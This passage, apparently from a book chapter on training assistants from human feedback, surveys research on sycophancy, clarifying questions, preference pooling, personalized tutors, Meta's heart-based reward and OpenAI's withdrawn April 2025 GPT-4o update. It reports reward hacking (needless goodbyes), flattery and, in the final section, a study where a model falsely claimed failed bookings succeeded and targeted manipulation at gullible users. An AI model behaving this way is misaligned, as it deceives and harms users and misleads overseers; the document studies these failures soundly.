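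Information about the user can also affect how readily an assistant agrees. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models.

Whether people want sycophantic assistants is disputed. A Stanford study published in *Science* in March 2026 compared 11 models with people giving advice on the same personal problems. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) summarizes the result: people approved of what the advice-seeker had done 39% of the time, and the models did so 49 percentage points more often. In experiments with 2,405 people, those who talked to a sycophantic assistant became surer that they were right and less willing to apologize, yet they trusted it more and wanted to use it again.

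By contrast, Conlon and Schwardmann's 1,500 participants rated a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic slightly less useful and less enjoyable than an ordinary one. They made decisions about money, fairness and similar matters, sometimes after talking to one of these chatbots. Unlike the more sycophantic chatbot, the ordinary one brought people with opposite leanings closer together even though it favored their side, apparently because it also gave them useful information.

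The two results are compatible. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, the Stanford experiments compared a sycophantic assistant with one instructed to resist the user, while their own compared an ordinary assistant with a more sycophantic one. People may like about as much agreement as they already get, which would give developers little commercial reason to increase or reduce it.

### Why a question loses to an answer

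Some ways of responding look worse in a comparison than they turn out to be. Suppose a user asks an assistant who won the football championship last year, and that 60 percent of users mean soccer while the rest mean American football. One reply names the soccer champions, and the other asks which sport the user means.

A person comparing the two replies sees a complete answer next to a clarifying question. Someone who meant soccer will pick the answer. Someone who meant American football may pick the question, but might also credit the other reply for attempting an answer. The question therefore gets at most 40% of the votes, although it would lead every user to the right answer one turn later. The crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF also favored direct advice over clarifying questions, by 7 points.

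*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply provides a function that also converts the text to lower case and removes common words, which the user didn't ask for. Another starts with questions about the user's requirements. A language model judging each reply's immediate helpfulness preferred the first reply because it looked more complete, even though its function was wrong.

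The remedy in both cases is to let the conversation continue before judging. TAMER was built on the assumption that trainers already consider where an action leads when they praise it. People comparing replies can consider where each one leads only if they can foresee the next turn, which is hard when they don't know how the assistant would use their answer.

### Scoring a reply by what happens next

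Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, built such a procedure for short factual questions. The second author had also developed TAMER. For each question they already had several acceptable answers, which different people had given because they understood it differently. The procedure creates one simulated user for each answer and then works as follows:

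1. The assistant proposes six clarifying questions and one direct answer.
2. A language model plays each user and responds to each clarifying question, knowing which answer that user wants.
3. The assistant gives a final answer to each user.
4. Each clarifying question scores the share of users who got the answer they wanted. The direct answer is scored the same way, and it wins ties.
5. The assistant is trained on the resulting comparisons.

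In the football example, with one simulated user for each sport, the question scores 100% and the soccer answer 50%, so the question wins.

The researchers trained three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each and tested them on 1,960 questions, 1,172 of them ambiguous. The scores below range from 0 to 100, rising when a model gives more of the acceptable answers and falling when it gives wrong ones.

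| How the assistant behaves | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, having only imitated example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, trained with an ordinary reward model that judges single replies | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, trained on simulated outcomes | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Decides whether to ask, trained on simulated outcomes | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

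Training on outcomes produced better questions than training on single replies, by 4 to 6 points. The ordinary reward model hardly improved on imitation for two of the three models.

Learning when to ask proved harder. The assistants that could decide for themselves asked about 60% of the time. Llama 2's decisions matched people's judgments of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random decisions. It did better at recognizing when it could safely answer directly. Asking also raised scores on unambiguous questions, where it should be unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that asking helps models recall correct answers. Another possible reason is that the simulated users knew the answer and hinted at it. The researchers discarded any response that contained the answer itself, but less obvious hints could have remained.

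The procedure also barely penalizes asking a question. Suppose 95% of real users mean soccer. The question still beats the direct answer, because the procedure simulates one user for each meaning, however rare that meaning is. Of every 100 real users, 95 would have to answer a pointless question for the sake of the other five. LookOut's designer assigned a penalty to unwanted questions for this reason. Zhang and colleagues' tie rule discourages them much less.

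CollabLLM does charge for the user's time. Wu and colleagues score a reply by simulating how the conversation might go on from there, with a language model playing the user, and averaging the results. Each simulated conversation scores

task success − length penalty + engagement.

The length penalty grows with the amount of text the user has to read and write, up to a maximum of 1. A language model rates engagement from 0 to 1. Suppose guessing what the user wants leads to a success score of 0.5, a length penalty of 0.6 because of the corrections, and an engagement score of 0.4. The total is 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.3. Asking first might lead to 0.8 − 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0. To save computing time, the simulation looks only a few turns ahead, and two turns worked well.

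The researchers trained a version of Llama 3.1 this way. In simulated conversations, it wrote documents closer to what the user had in mind, and it solved 16.5% of a set of hard mathematics problems, up from 11% before training, while producing almost a third less text. Its interactivity score for documents doubled from 46 to 92, but this is weaker evidence because the model had been rewarded in training for doing well on a very similar judgment.

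In another test, 201 online workers wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with CollabLLM, the untrained model, or the untrained model instructed to ask questions. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM than with the plain untrained model, and the work took 10.4% less time. People took even longer with the instructed model than with the plain untrained model because it kept asking needless questions. One person complained that the untrained model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". Here, learning to ask also made an assistant less sycophantic. But CollabLLM annoyed people too, sometimes by asking for information they had already given.

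On questions it had not been trained for, CollabLLM asked for clarification more often, whether or not there was a reason to.

| Assistant | Asks when the question is ambiguous | Asks when the question is clear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 before training | 16% | 10% |
| CollabLLM | 53% | 28% |

This is an improvement only if users are unclear often enough. If a wanted question gains 3 points and an unwanted one loses 1, as in the LookOut example, CollabLLM's extra questions are worthwhile when more than about 14% of requests are ambiguous. If an unwanted question loses 3 points, the threshold rises to 33%. A simulated user shows impatience only if a designer builds it in, so the penalty for an unwanted question has to be measured with real people.

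### Are people's mistakes random?

The formula for fitting a reward model, which statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model, assumes that how often people pick one reply over another depends only on the gap between the two replies' rewards. Under this assumption, if 64% of people prefer a warm reply to a neutral one and 64% prefer the neutral one to a curt one, the two gaps add up to 1.15, and 76% should prefer the warm reply to the curt one.

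Real choices vary for reasons the formula leaves out. One is that people disagree. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of the people in Community Alignment prefer paragraphs to lists, while the majority prefers lists. If each of them always chose paragraphs and everyone else always chose lists, the formula would give a gap of 1.5, the same as if every person chose lists 82% of the time. Choices also depend on the setting, as the opposite verdicts on jokes show. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, lists as an open question whether judging replies all day changes what a person prefers.

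The assumption causes the most error when one quality is easier to see than another. Anyone can tell that a reply is warm, but checking whether it is accurate takes knowledge and time. Suppose people care more about accuracy, but notice errors so seldom that they pick the accurate reply only 55% of the time, while they pick the warm one 64% of the time. The formula converts these rates into gaps of 0.20 for accuracy and 0.58 for warmth, so a warm reply with an error will score higher than a cool, correct one. The reward model gives more weight to warmth because it is easier to notice, even though people care more about accuracy. The misconceptions in Sharma and colleagues' study point to the same problem, since people's judgments became less reliable as the truth became harder to check. Manner is nearly always easy to notice, so comparisons may give it too much weight.

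The formula can work without describing people exactly. If people choose the better reply more often than not, the reward model can usually rank two replies correctly even when it misjudges how much better one is, and finding the best reply mainly requires the right order. Random mistakes also cancel out over thousands of pairs. A model using Sharma and colleagues' 23 features and the same kind of formula correctly predicted 71.3% of choices it had not been fitted to, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion adjustable numbers trained on the same data. People also rate assistants more highly after this training.

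This defense is fairly strong for choices about manner alone. When two replies contain the same refund instructions, people can see everything that matters, and ranking the replies correctly is enough. The defense is weaker when the assistant has to trade manner against accuracy, because the outcome then depends on how much better one reply is in each respect. High ratings can't settle the matter either, since raters may overlook the same errors as the people who compared the replies. More votes would reduce random mistakes but not these shared ones. To catch those, people need to see more before they choose, such as a source to check or the next turn of the conversation.

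## Learning for each person: tutors that adapt to how a student wants to be taught

When developers pool many people's comparisons, the assistant learns one manner and uses it with everyone, including the 36 people in 100 who wanted the train refund instructions without the sympathy. Collecting more votes would not help them, because they really did want something different from the other 64.

Some students want a tutor to explain things, and others want questions that let them reach the answer themselves. In *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (October 2026) built a tutor that infers from the conversation which of the two a student wants. Building such a tutor makes sense only if teaching every student the same way would lose something important.

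### What a vote leaves out

Suppose 60% of an assistant's users slightly prefer brief replies and 40% strongly prefer full ones. A brief reply is worth 1 to each user in the larger group, and a full reply is worth 3 to each user in the smaller one. Neither group gets anything from the other kind of reply. For 100 users, the totals are:

| What the assistant writes | 60 users who prefer brief replies | 40 users who prefer full replies | Total |
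|---|---|---|---|
| Always brief replies | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Always full replies | 0 | 120 | 120 |
| Whichever the user prefers | 60 | 120 | 180 |

Each comparison counts as one vote, however much the reply helps, so brief replies win 60 to 40 even though full ones do twice as much good. Training can then magnify this majority, as with the sympathetic reply about trains, until the assistant writes brief replies almost every time.

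The votes would be the same if full replies were worth only 0.3 to the smaller group, but brief replies would then be the better choice. The comparisons can't distinguish the two cases. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this is a general limit. When people differ for reasons missing from the reward model's input, which they call hidden context, no method can always rank replies by their average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. In their example, most users of an assistant for college applicants come from high-income families. Most users vote against hearing about a grant for low-income students, so the assistant stops mentioning it to the few who need it.

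They also worked out that the reward model instead ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of votes it wins against the others. With two options this is a majority vote, but adding a third can change the winner. Suppose the developer adds a full reply with jokes. The larger group ranks it last, and the smaller group ranks it between the plain full reply and the brief one.

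| Reply | Against brief | Against full | Against full with jokes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Full | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Full with jokes | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The full reply now scores highest, although 60% of users still prefer the brief one. In this example the change does more good, but only by chance, because the votes don't measure how much anyone cares. People can also manipulate the count. If the larger group pretends to like the jokes better than the plain full reply, the full reply's average falls to 40% and the brief reply wins again.

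The proof assumes unlimited comparisons in which every pair is equally likely to appear. Pooling is also less harmful when the hidden differences affect all replies in the same random way, because the learned ranking then matches the ranking by average benefit. Averaging numerical ratings would account for how strongly people feel, but Yu and colleagues found that people use rating scales inconsistently. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

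Their remedy, distributional preference learning, has the reward model predict a range of scores for each reply instead of one number. Developers can take a wide range as a sign that people disagree. They tested the method on HH-RLHF, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. When they trained on each half alone, the replies accounted for 89% of the variation in scores for one half and 77% for the other. When they trained on both halves together, the figure fell to 53%, correctly indicating that the model lacked information that affected the ratings.

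A developer can also have the assistant avoid replies that some people might score very low. On prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers, this cautious scoring ranked the harmful reply higher 13% of the time, compared with 25% for an ordinary reward model. But the method doesn't identify who wants what. In the example above, it would show that users disagree about length, but not which of them want short replies.

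### How far people differ

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people from 75 countries what they wanted from a language model, then recorded 8,011 of their conversations with 21 models. People largely agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, and rated the importance of each at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They agreed much less about whether it should reflect their values, which they rated at 54 on average, with widely spread answers.

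Shen and colleagues grouped many of these people's descriptions of their ideal assistant by the style each emphasized most. In the training data, 254 people wanted a warm assistant and 326 an impersonal one, while 127 wanted short answers and 75 wanted thorough ones. The split between short and thorough answers, 63% to 37%, is close to the invented example, though nobody measured how strongly these people felt.

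*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger survey, more about values than manner, in which 15,000 people in five countries chose among replies that expressed different values. Preferences varied widely within every country, but the English replies of 21 language models matched only 41% of them. A narrow range of replies also limits what a model can learn about manner, because nobody can choose a short reply if all four are long. Asking a model for four deliberately different replies raised the share of sets that included traditional values from 15% to 60%. The team used this technique to collect the 233,319 comparisons in the Community Alignment dataset.

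People's preferences about manner may also differ between countries. In one study from *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 2,400 people in six countries chatted with different versions of one chatbot. In Brazil, a more humanlike manner made people say they trusted the chatbot more and would use it again. In Japan, a version with a human name, emojis and an informal tone, but no extra warmth, had the opposite effect. Only about 100 people per country saw each version, and the researchers treat the country results as exploratory.

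### How the tutor learns

Shen and colleagues' tutor is a small language model with two adapters, one for direct instruction and one for guided questioning. An adapter is a set of extra weights that changes how a model writes while the model's own weights stay fixed. The feedback is whatever the student says next. Training repeats four steps:

1. The tutor writes a short turn using one adapter, and a student who wants that style replies.
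2. If the reply shows that the student was satisfied, the adapter stays as it is.
3. Otherwise, an unmodified copy of the model receives a description of the style and the student's reply as a hint. It goes through the tutor's turn and calculates, at each point, how likely every possible next word would be in light of the hint.
4. The training program adjusts the adapter so that its own probabilities, without the hint, move closer to those of the copy.

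The program measures the distance between the two at each point by

D = Σ p(v) · ln(p(v) / q(v)),

where p(v) is the copy's probability for word v, q(v) is the adapter's, and the sum runs over the possible words. Suppose a student complains, "You're just telling me facts again; ask me a real question instead." The tutor's turn could have begun with "What", which starts a question, or "Force", which starts an explanation. If the adapter gives "What" a probability of 10% and the copy gives it 70%, D is 1.03. Raising the adapter's figure to 50% reduces D to 0.08. Unlike a press of a "bad" button, the complaint also tells the tutor what to do instead.

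The researchers then trained a router, a small classifier that reads the conversation after each student reply and chooses an adapter. They trained it on data from 400 lessons in which each adapter had taught both kinds of student, so the router could not infer the student's preference from the tutor's style.

The system learns two ways of teaching from many students, then identifies which one a new student wants. Once finished, it stores nothing about any individual, whereas Cobot learned a separate policy for each user. Learning from many students avoids the shortage of data per person, since each adapter was trained on 25,600 tutor turns, far more than one student could react to.

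### How well it fit the students

To judge fit, another language model read two complete lessons along with the student's hidden preference and chose the lesson that better suited that preference. It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and the result was a tie if the two choices differed. With ties counted as half a win, the adaptive tutor won 63% of comparisons with a tutor that always explained and 69% with one that always asked questions. The researchers also counted how many student replies contained no objection.

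| Tutor | Students who want explanations | Students who want questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.8% | 73.5% | 75.6% |
| Always explains | 81.9% | 68.3% | 75.1% |
| Always asks questions | 62.3% | 84.1% | 73.2% |
| Router chooses a written instruction | 77.1% | 82.5% | 79.8% |
| Router chooses an adapter | 80.6% | 83.5% | 82.1% |
| Knows the student's preference | 81.9% | 83.4% | 82.7% |

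Each fixed style pleased one group of students but made lessons worse for the other, while the adaptive tutor did almost as well as one that knew each student's preference from the start. Much of the improvement came from identifying the student's preference, since giving the original model a written instruction achieved more than half of the gain. The adaptive tutor won 55% of its comparisons with this simpler version, and three volunteers who compared 100 pairs of lessons preferred the adaptive tutor 56% of the time.

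The student's reactions also helped. Adapters trained with the hint won 56% of comparisons with adapters trained on the style description alone. But training adapters to imitate replies written with the hint worked about as well as the more elaborate method.

### Combining and switching preferences

A person may want two things at once, such as warmth and brevity. Shen and colleagues tested this on single replies to ordinary requests, not on tutoring. They trained four adapters, for warm, impersonal, concise and thorough replies, and combined them by adding up their weights. For a warm and concise reply, the mixture is

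0.75 × warm − 0.25 × impersonal + 0.75 × concise − 0.25 × thorough.

Subtracting part of each opposite style strengthens the contrast. In a preliminary test, a mixture made this way won 70% of comparisons with a model instructed to use both styles, while a plain average of the two adapters won 50%.

Some manners combine more easily than others. When the router had identified both preferences correctly, the warm and concise mixture beat the warm adapter 89% of the time and the concise adapter 72% of the time. The impersonal and thorough mixture also beat both of its component adapters. Neither of the other two mixtures beat both of theirs, and the warm and thorough mixture did about as well as the thorough adapter alone.

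In another test, the student's preference changed once during the lesson without warning. These are the shares of student replies without an objection, averaged over changes in both directions:

| Tutor | Before the change | At the change | One turn later | Two turns later | After that |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.4% | 64.1% | 73.7% | 69.0% | 70.3% |
| Always explains | 74.9% | 62.7% | 73.7% | 65.1% | 71.0% |
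| Adaptive tutor | 84.9% | 62.5% | 74.3% | 71.8% | 70.7% |
| Knows of the change in advance | 86.4% | 70.8% | 74.7% | 73.4% | 74.0% |

Over whole lessons, the adaptive tutor had the highest satisfaction of any tutor except the one that was told about the change in the student's preference. Most of its lead came before the change. Its recovery after one turn, which Shen and colleagues take as a sign that it adapted, is weak evidence, because the original model recovered almost as much without adapting. In 338 of 1,000 lessons the adaptive tutor never switched to the right adapter, although some of those lessons ended soon after the change. The router was trained only on students with fixed preferences, and the earlier conversation may have kept pointing to the old preference.

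### Simulated students and real people

A language model played every student in the tutoring experiments, with instructions to prefer one teaching style and complain when it got the other. Human annotators checked a sample of its reactions against the assigned preference. This check shows that the model followed its instructions, but not that real students behave this way, since a bored teenager may just type "ok" instead of complaining.

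Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, measured how far simulated users can differ from the people they represent. GPT-4o played participants from the PRISM dataset, talked to four assistants and ranked them. The simulated users ranked the assistants in the same overall order as people did, but picked a given person's favorite only 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on the favorite 69% of the time. Better simulators exist now, but the result suggests that simulated students are more reliable for judging which tutor is better overall than for predicting what a particular student would like.

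The same study tested personalization with 530 participants from 52 countries, who returned two years after the original project and talked to four assistants without knowing which was which. The researchers had trained one assistant on everyone's preferences together. A second also had a personal code for each participant, a short list of learned numbers that the model reads before the person's message. Each code combines components shared by all users, so people with few ratings can benefit from other people's data. The third assistant received a written description of the person, and the fourth had no extra training.

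| Assistant | Share of people choosing its first reply | Later rating, compared with no extra training (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Personal code | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| No extra training | 22.0% | – |
| Description in words | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Personal codes added only about 1.5 points beyond pooled training. This suggests that a shared manner does not fail badly, at least in general conversation. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people share many preferences, and that a pooled model can also learn which manner suits which kind of question. The gain may also have been small because each person supplied only about six conversations. The description in words did worst, partly because it led to shorter replies. The models were small, so it might work better in a leading assistant.

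Both assistants with extra training were also more sycophantic than the one without it, and people rated sycophantic replies higher. Giving each person their own preference model doesn't correct for bad preferences, such as a preference for sycophancy.

Robotics researchers have kept preferences apart in another way. Adikari, Peng and colleagues (July 2026), in *LEMUR*, trained a separate reward model for each teacher, and then a set of policies that weight the teachers differently. With two teachers, a policy maximizes

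w · r₁ + (1 − w) · r₂,

where r₁ and r₂ are the teachers' learned rewards and w runs from 0 to 1 across the set. Each person can then choose the policy that suits them. In simulated movement and robot-arm tasks, this worked much better than pooling the teachers' comparisons or averaging their rewards. The scoring favored it somewhat, because each teacher was matched with the best of several policies, while the pooled methods had only one to offer.

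Most of LEMUR's teachers were short programs. The only human teachers were the paper's authors, who gave 200 comparisons each. One wanted a simulated cheetah to run fast, and the other wanted it to move calmly. The trial shows that the method can run on human feedback, but not how well it would work with people who have never seen the system.

### Memory and privacy

An assistant that serves one person for months has to remember how that person likes to be helped. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, tested how well assistants do this with four simulated users based on characters from television comedies. Each user had 14 preferences, such as how much detail to give and whether to ask before acting, and some differed between work and personal life. After 99 sessions, assistants with the best memory system chose the right manner 59.2% of the time, compared with 49.6%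 for assistants with no memory. Three other memory systems made no difference, because they retrieved what the user had done in earlier sessions but rarely how the user had wanted it done.

The best system kept its notes in a file that the assistant read in full, but it often carried a preference from one setting into the other. When a user wanted different manners at work and at home, it got both right only 14% of the time, compared with 22% without memory. When the researchers told the assistants the right preference, the assistants nearly always selected it but did not always follow it. Some chose to hide their reasoning and then explained it anyway. Four simulated users are too few to show how often this would happen in practice, but the results show that storing a preference does not ensure that an assistant will apply it correctly.

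Remembering people also means keeping data about them. Kirk and colleagues asked participants how acceptable they found various ways of personalizing an assistant. Methods that rely on what people deliberately tell it, such as ratings and stated preferences, averaged 74 out of 100, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences from chat history, demographics, psychological traits or bodily reactions. Shen and colleagues' tutor avoids much of this problem because it uses only the current conversation, but it has to work out the same student's preference again in every lesson.

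### Does the manner students like teach them best?

A student who dislikes questions may need them most. People often discover that they haven't understood something when they can't answer a question about it. In Shen and colleagues' training, however, a student who wants explanations complains when the tutor asks a question, and the adapter learns to ask fewer. If such students would score 60 on an exam after explanations and 70 after questions, the training would make them happier but leave their scores 10 points lower.

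The experiments cannot show whether this happens, because they measured fit, objections and the tutor's factual errors, and no student took an exam. Shen and colleagues warn that the simulated students' satisfaction is not evidence of learning. Similarly, *Mind the Style* (2026) concludes from earlier research on chatbots that a friendly style may please people without helping them perform a task better.

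Researchers could test this directly by asking real students which style they prefer, randomly assigning them to a tutor that uses one style or the other, and giving everyone the same exam some weeks later. If students learned more from the style they preferred, whichever it was, the tutor would be right to follow their wishes. If questions worked better for students whatever their preference, the tutor should keep asking them and adapt only things like tone, pace and the length of each turn.

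## Learning from one-click reactions: Meta AI's heart emoji and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Most people who use a chat assistant never explain what is wrong with a reply, but many assistants let them react with one click, such as a heart, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Developers can collect millions of these reactions from people who are using the assistant for their own purposes. In 2025 Meta reported that an assistant trained to earn hearts had begun saying goodbye to users who weren't ending the conversation. The same year, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT, trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, because it flattered users.

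### Training an assistant to earn hearts

People chatting with Meta AI can hold a finger on a reply and choose a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's assistant to earn more of these hearts because they thought hired raters, who follow a company's guidelines, might not want what ordinary users want.

Users gave a heart to about 0.1% of replies, but at Meta's scale that was enough to learn from. Hearts are plainly positive, and people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the assistant in the second week. A 10-percentage-point increase in the share of replies with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. For someone with a 50% chance of staying, 8% higher odds means a chance of about 52%. This is only a correlation, since people who like an assistant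 tend both to give hearts and to come back.

The training had three steps.

1. **Collect examples.** The researchers took a million replies, each with up to ten earlier turns of the conversation. They made sure that 100,000 of the replies had a heart, because a random million would have contained only about 1,000.
2. **Train a reward model.** It learned to predict the probability that a user would give a reply a heart.
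3. **Train the assistant.** It wrote four replies to a message, the reward model scored them, and training made the best one more likely, with the usual penalty for drifting.

A reply without a heart counted as a zero, even though most people who like a reply don't react to it. TAMER does not treat missing feedback this way. Doing so causes less trouble here because the reward model learns from many users at once. If users give hearts to two in 1,000 cheerful replies and one in 1,000 plain ones, the model can learn that cheerful replies are more likely to get a heart, although nearly all replies of both kinds get none.

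Users also give each heart to a single reply, which makes it harder to interpret than a choice between two replies. To test how much this matters, the researchers randomly removed one reply from each pair in a public dataset of comparisons and trained a reward model on the rest. Its accuracy at choosing the better of two replies was only 3% lower than that of a model trained on the full pairs.

Given one reply that had received a heart and one that hadn't, the heart model scored the first higher about 85% of the time. The researchers also used it to score ten versions of the assistant on the same 10,000 messages. The correlation between a version's average score and its effect on the rate of hearts in live tests was 0.95, where 1 would be perfect. Meta could therefore estimate before a release whether users would give the new version more hearts. However, the model was poor at telling true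 replies from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals because people seldom give them hearts. Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

### What more hearts cost

The researchers trained three versions of the assistant. All three used a helpfulness score weighted 0.7 and a safety score weighted 0.3, both based on hired raters' judgments. The weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The researchers then randomly assigned users to one of the versions, and each version answered at least a million messages.

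| | Hearts weighted 0 | Hearts weighted 0.1 | Hearts weighted 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies, approximately | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies on a safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% with the smaller weight and by 28% with the larger one. The 95% confidence interval for the first figure is about 1% to 19%. This interval may be too narrow because the calculation treats every message as independent, although one enthusiastic user can send many messages and give many hearts.

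The most visible change was that replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks. Their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual conversation, where people often want a warm tone.

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%, but percentages of a reward score mean little because only the gaps between scores matter. If the scores follow the usual formula for comparisons, the gap of 0.25 between the original assistant and the most heart-trained version means that raters would prefer the original's reply about 56% of the time. This is a modest loss, but the benefit to users is also hard to establish. A 28% increase in hearts is only 28 more per 100,000 replies. By the researchers' estimate of how hearts relate to staying, that increase would go with about 0.02% higher odds that a user stays.

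### Goodbyes from an assistant that wanted nothing to end

In the training data, a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average reply to receive a heart. People tend to give hearts when they leave, which is also when an assistant tends to say "bye". The goodbye doesn't cause the heart, but the reward model only learns which replies get hearts, so it gave goodbyes a high score wherever they appeared.

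The assistant then learned to produce goodbyes. In one example, it told a user who had just said hello how nice it had been to chat. When another user typed gibberish several times, the version with the largest weight on hearts said goodbye after every message. Both heart-trained versions also ended their replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the original.

This is reward hacking. The study counted hearts per reply, so it cannot rule out that some of the increase came from shorter conversations. Suppose one conversation in 100 ends with a heart and each conversation has ten replies. That is one heart per 1,000 replies. If needless goodbyes cut the average conversation to eight replies, the rate rises by 25% even though the number of hearts stays the same.

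Han and colleagues limited the problem by trying several weights and preferring the smaller one, which raised the share of goodbyes but did not cause the endless repetition. For future work, they proposed the better remedy of rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. In their training, each score had its own set of messages, so apparently nothing penalized a needless goodbye on the messages used for hearts.

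| Reply | Helpfulness score | Predicted chance of a heart |
|---|---|---|
| Greets the user and offers help | 1.5 | 2% |
| Says goodbye | 0.4 | 4% |

If replies are ranked by hearts alone, the goodbye wins. If only replies with a helpfulness score of at least 1.2 are eligible, the greeting wins. A goodbye at the end of a conversation is helpful, so it would meet the threshold and could still get a heart. The threshold is a limit, like a ban on calls during funerals, so extra hearts can't make up for a low helpfulness score. It works only as well as the helpfulness score does, and a reply that flatters both users and raters would pass.

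### How GPT-4o became a flatterer

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a model used in ChatGPT, caused a problem that was harder to notice than an unwanted "bye", which is easy to count. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI published two accounts of what happened.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A second post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on May 2 with more detail. The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of the assistant's memory of each user, and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI had tested many of the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial.

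Before the release, the combined model went through several checks:

- **Automatic tests.** Its results generally looked good, including on tests of behavior. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.
- **A live trial.** A small number of users tried the model and seemed to like it. OpenAI judged this by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their choices between replies and how they used the assistant.
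- **Conversations with expert testers.** Some testers said the model felt slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy in particular.

OpenAI released the update despite testers' unease because users in the trial liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial was a weak check for flattery because it relied partly on the same kind of clicks that the model had been trained to earn. A model that had learned to win approval by flattering users would be expected to do well in it.

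The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use and user feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI was surer of these events than of their cause.

| Claim | How firmly OpenAI made it |
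|---|---|
| The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks | As a fact |
| Some expert testers felt that the model was off | As a fact |
| Several changes tipped the model into sycophancy together | As an early assessment |
| The changes weakened the main reward, which had held sycophancy in check | As a belief |
| The clicks amplified the shift | As likely |
| Memory makes sycophancy worse | Seen in some cases, with no evidence of a general effect |

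Neither account describes retraining the model without the clicks, which would have been the most direct test of their effect. The accounts also leave unclear how much of the use of clicks was new. The first says OpenAI already used such clicks to shape its models, while the second describes an additional reward introduced with this update.

Still, the explanation is plausible, and the formula for training on rewards shows how changes that look harmless separately can together make an assistant flatter users. Suppose an assistant starts out equally likely to give a candid or a flattering reply, the total reward for the candid one is 0.3 higher, and the penalty for drifting, k, is 0.1. After training, it flatters about 5% of the time. One change that shifts the gap by 0.15 toward flattery raises this to 18%, which a company might miss. Three such changes raise it to 82%.

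OpenAI said it would begin treating problems with a model's personality, reliability or honesty as reasons to block a launch, even when trial users liked the model and the only evidence against it was testers' impressions. It would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It also promised to announce even small changes and describe their known limitations. In its first account, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction in training.

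### Manipulating the users who reward it

GPT-4o changed its manner with everyone, but an assistant could also learn to flatter only people who respond well to flattery. Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed this in simulation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained a small language model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Language models played all the users, gave all the ratings and wrote the starting situations for the conversations.

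The model started out behaving well almost everywhere, then learned harmful behavior within a few rounds of training:

- When users longed to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rewarded encouragement, it encouraged them.
- When a tool for booking travel failed, it claimed that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip.
- When users asked about politics, it agreed strongly with whatever they seemed to believe, including extreme views.

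In these tests, bad behavior could win over every simulated user. The researchers then changed the first situation so that only some users responded this way, and described those users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users were just 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else sensible advice. It still learned to do this when they weren't explicitly described as gullible.

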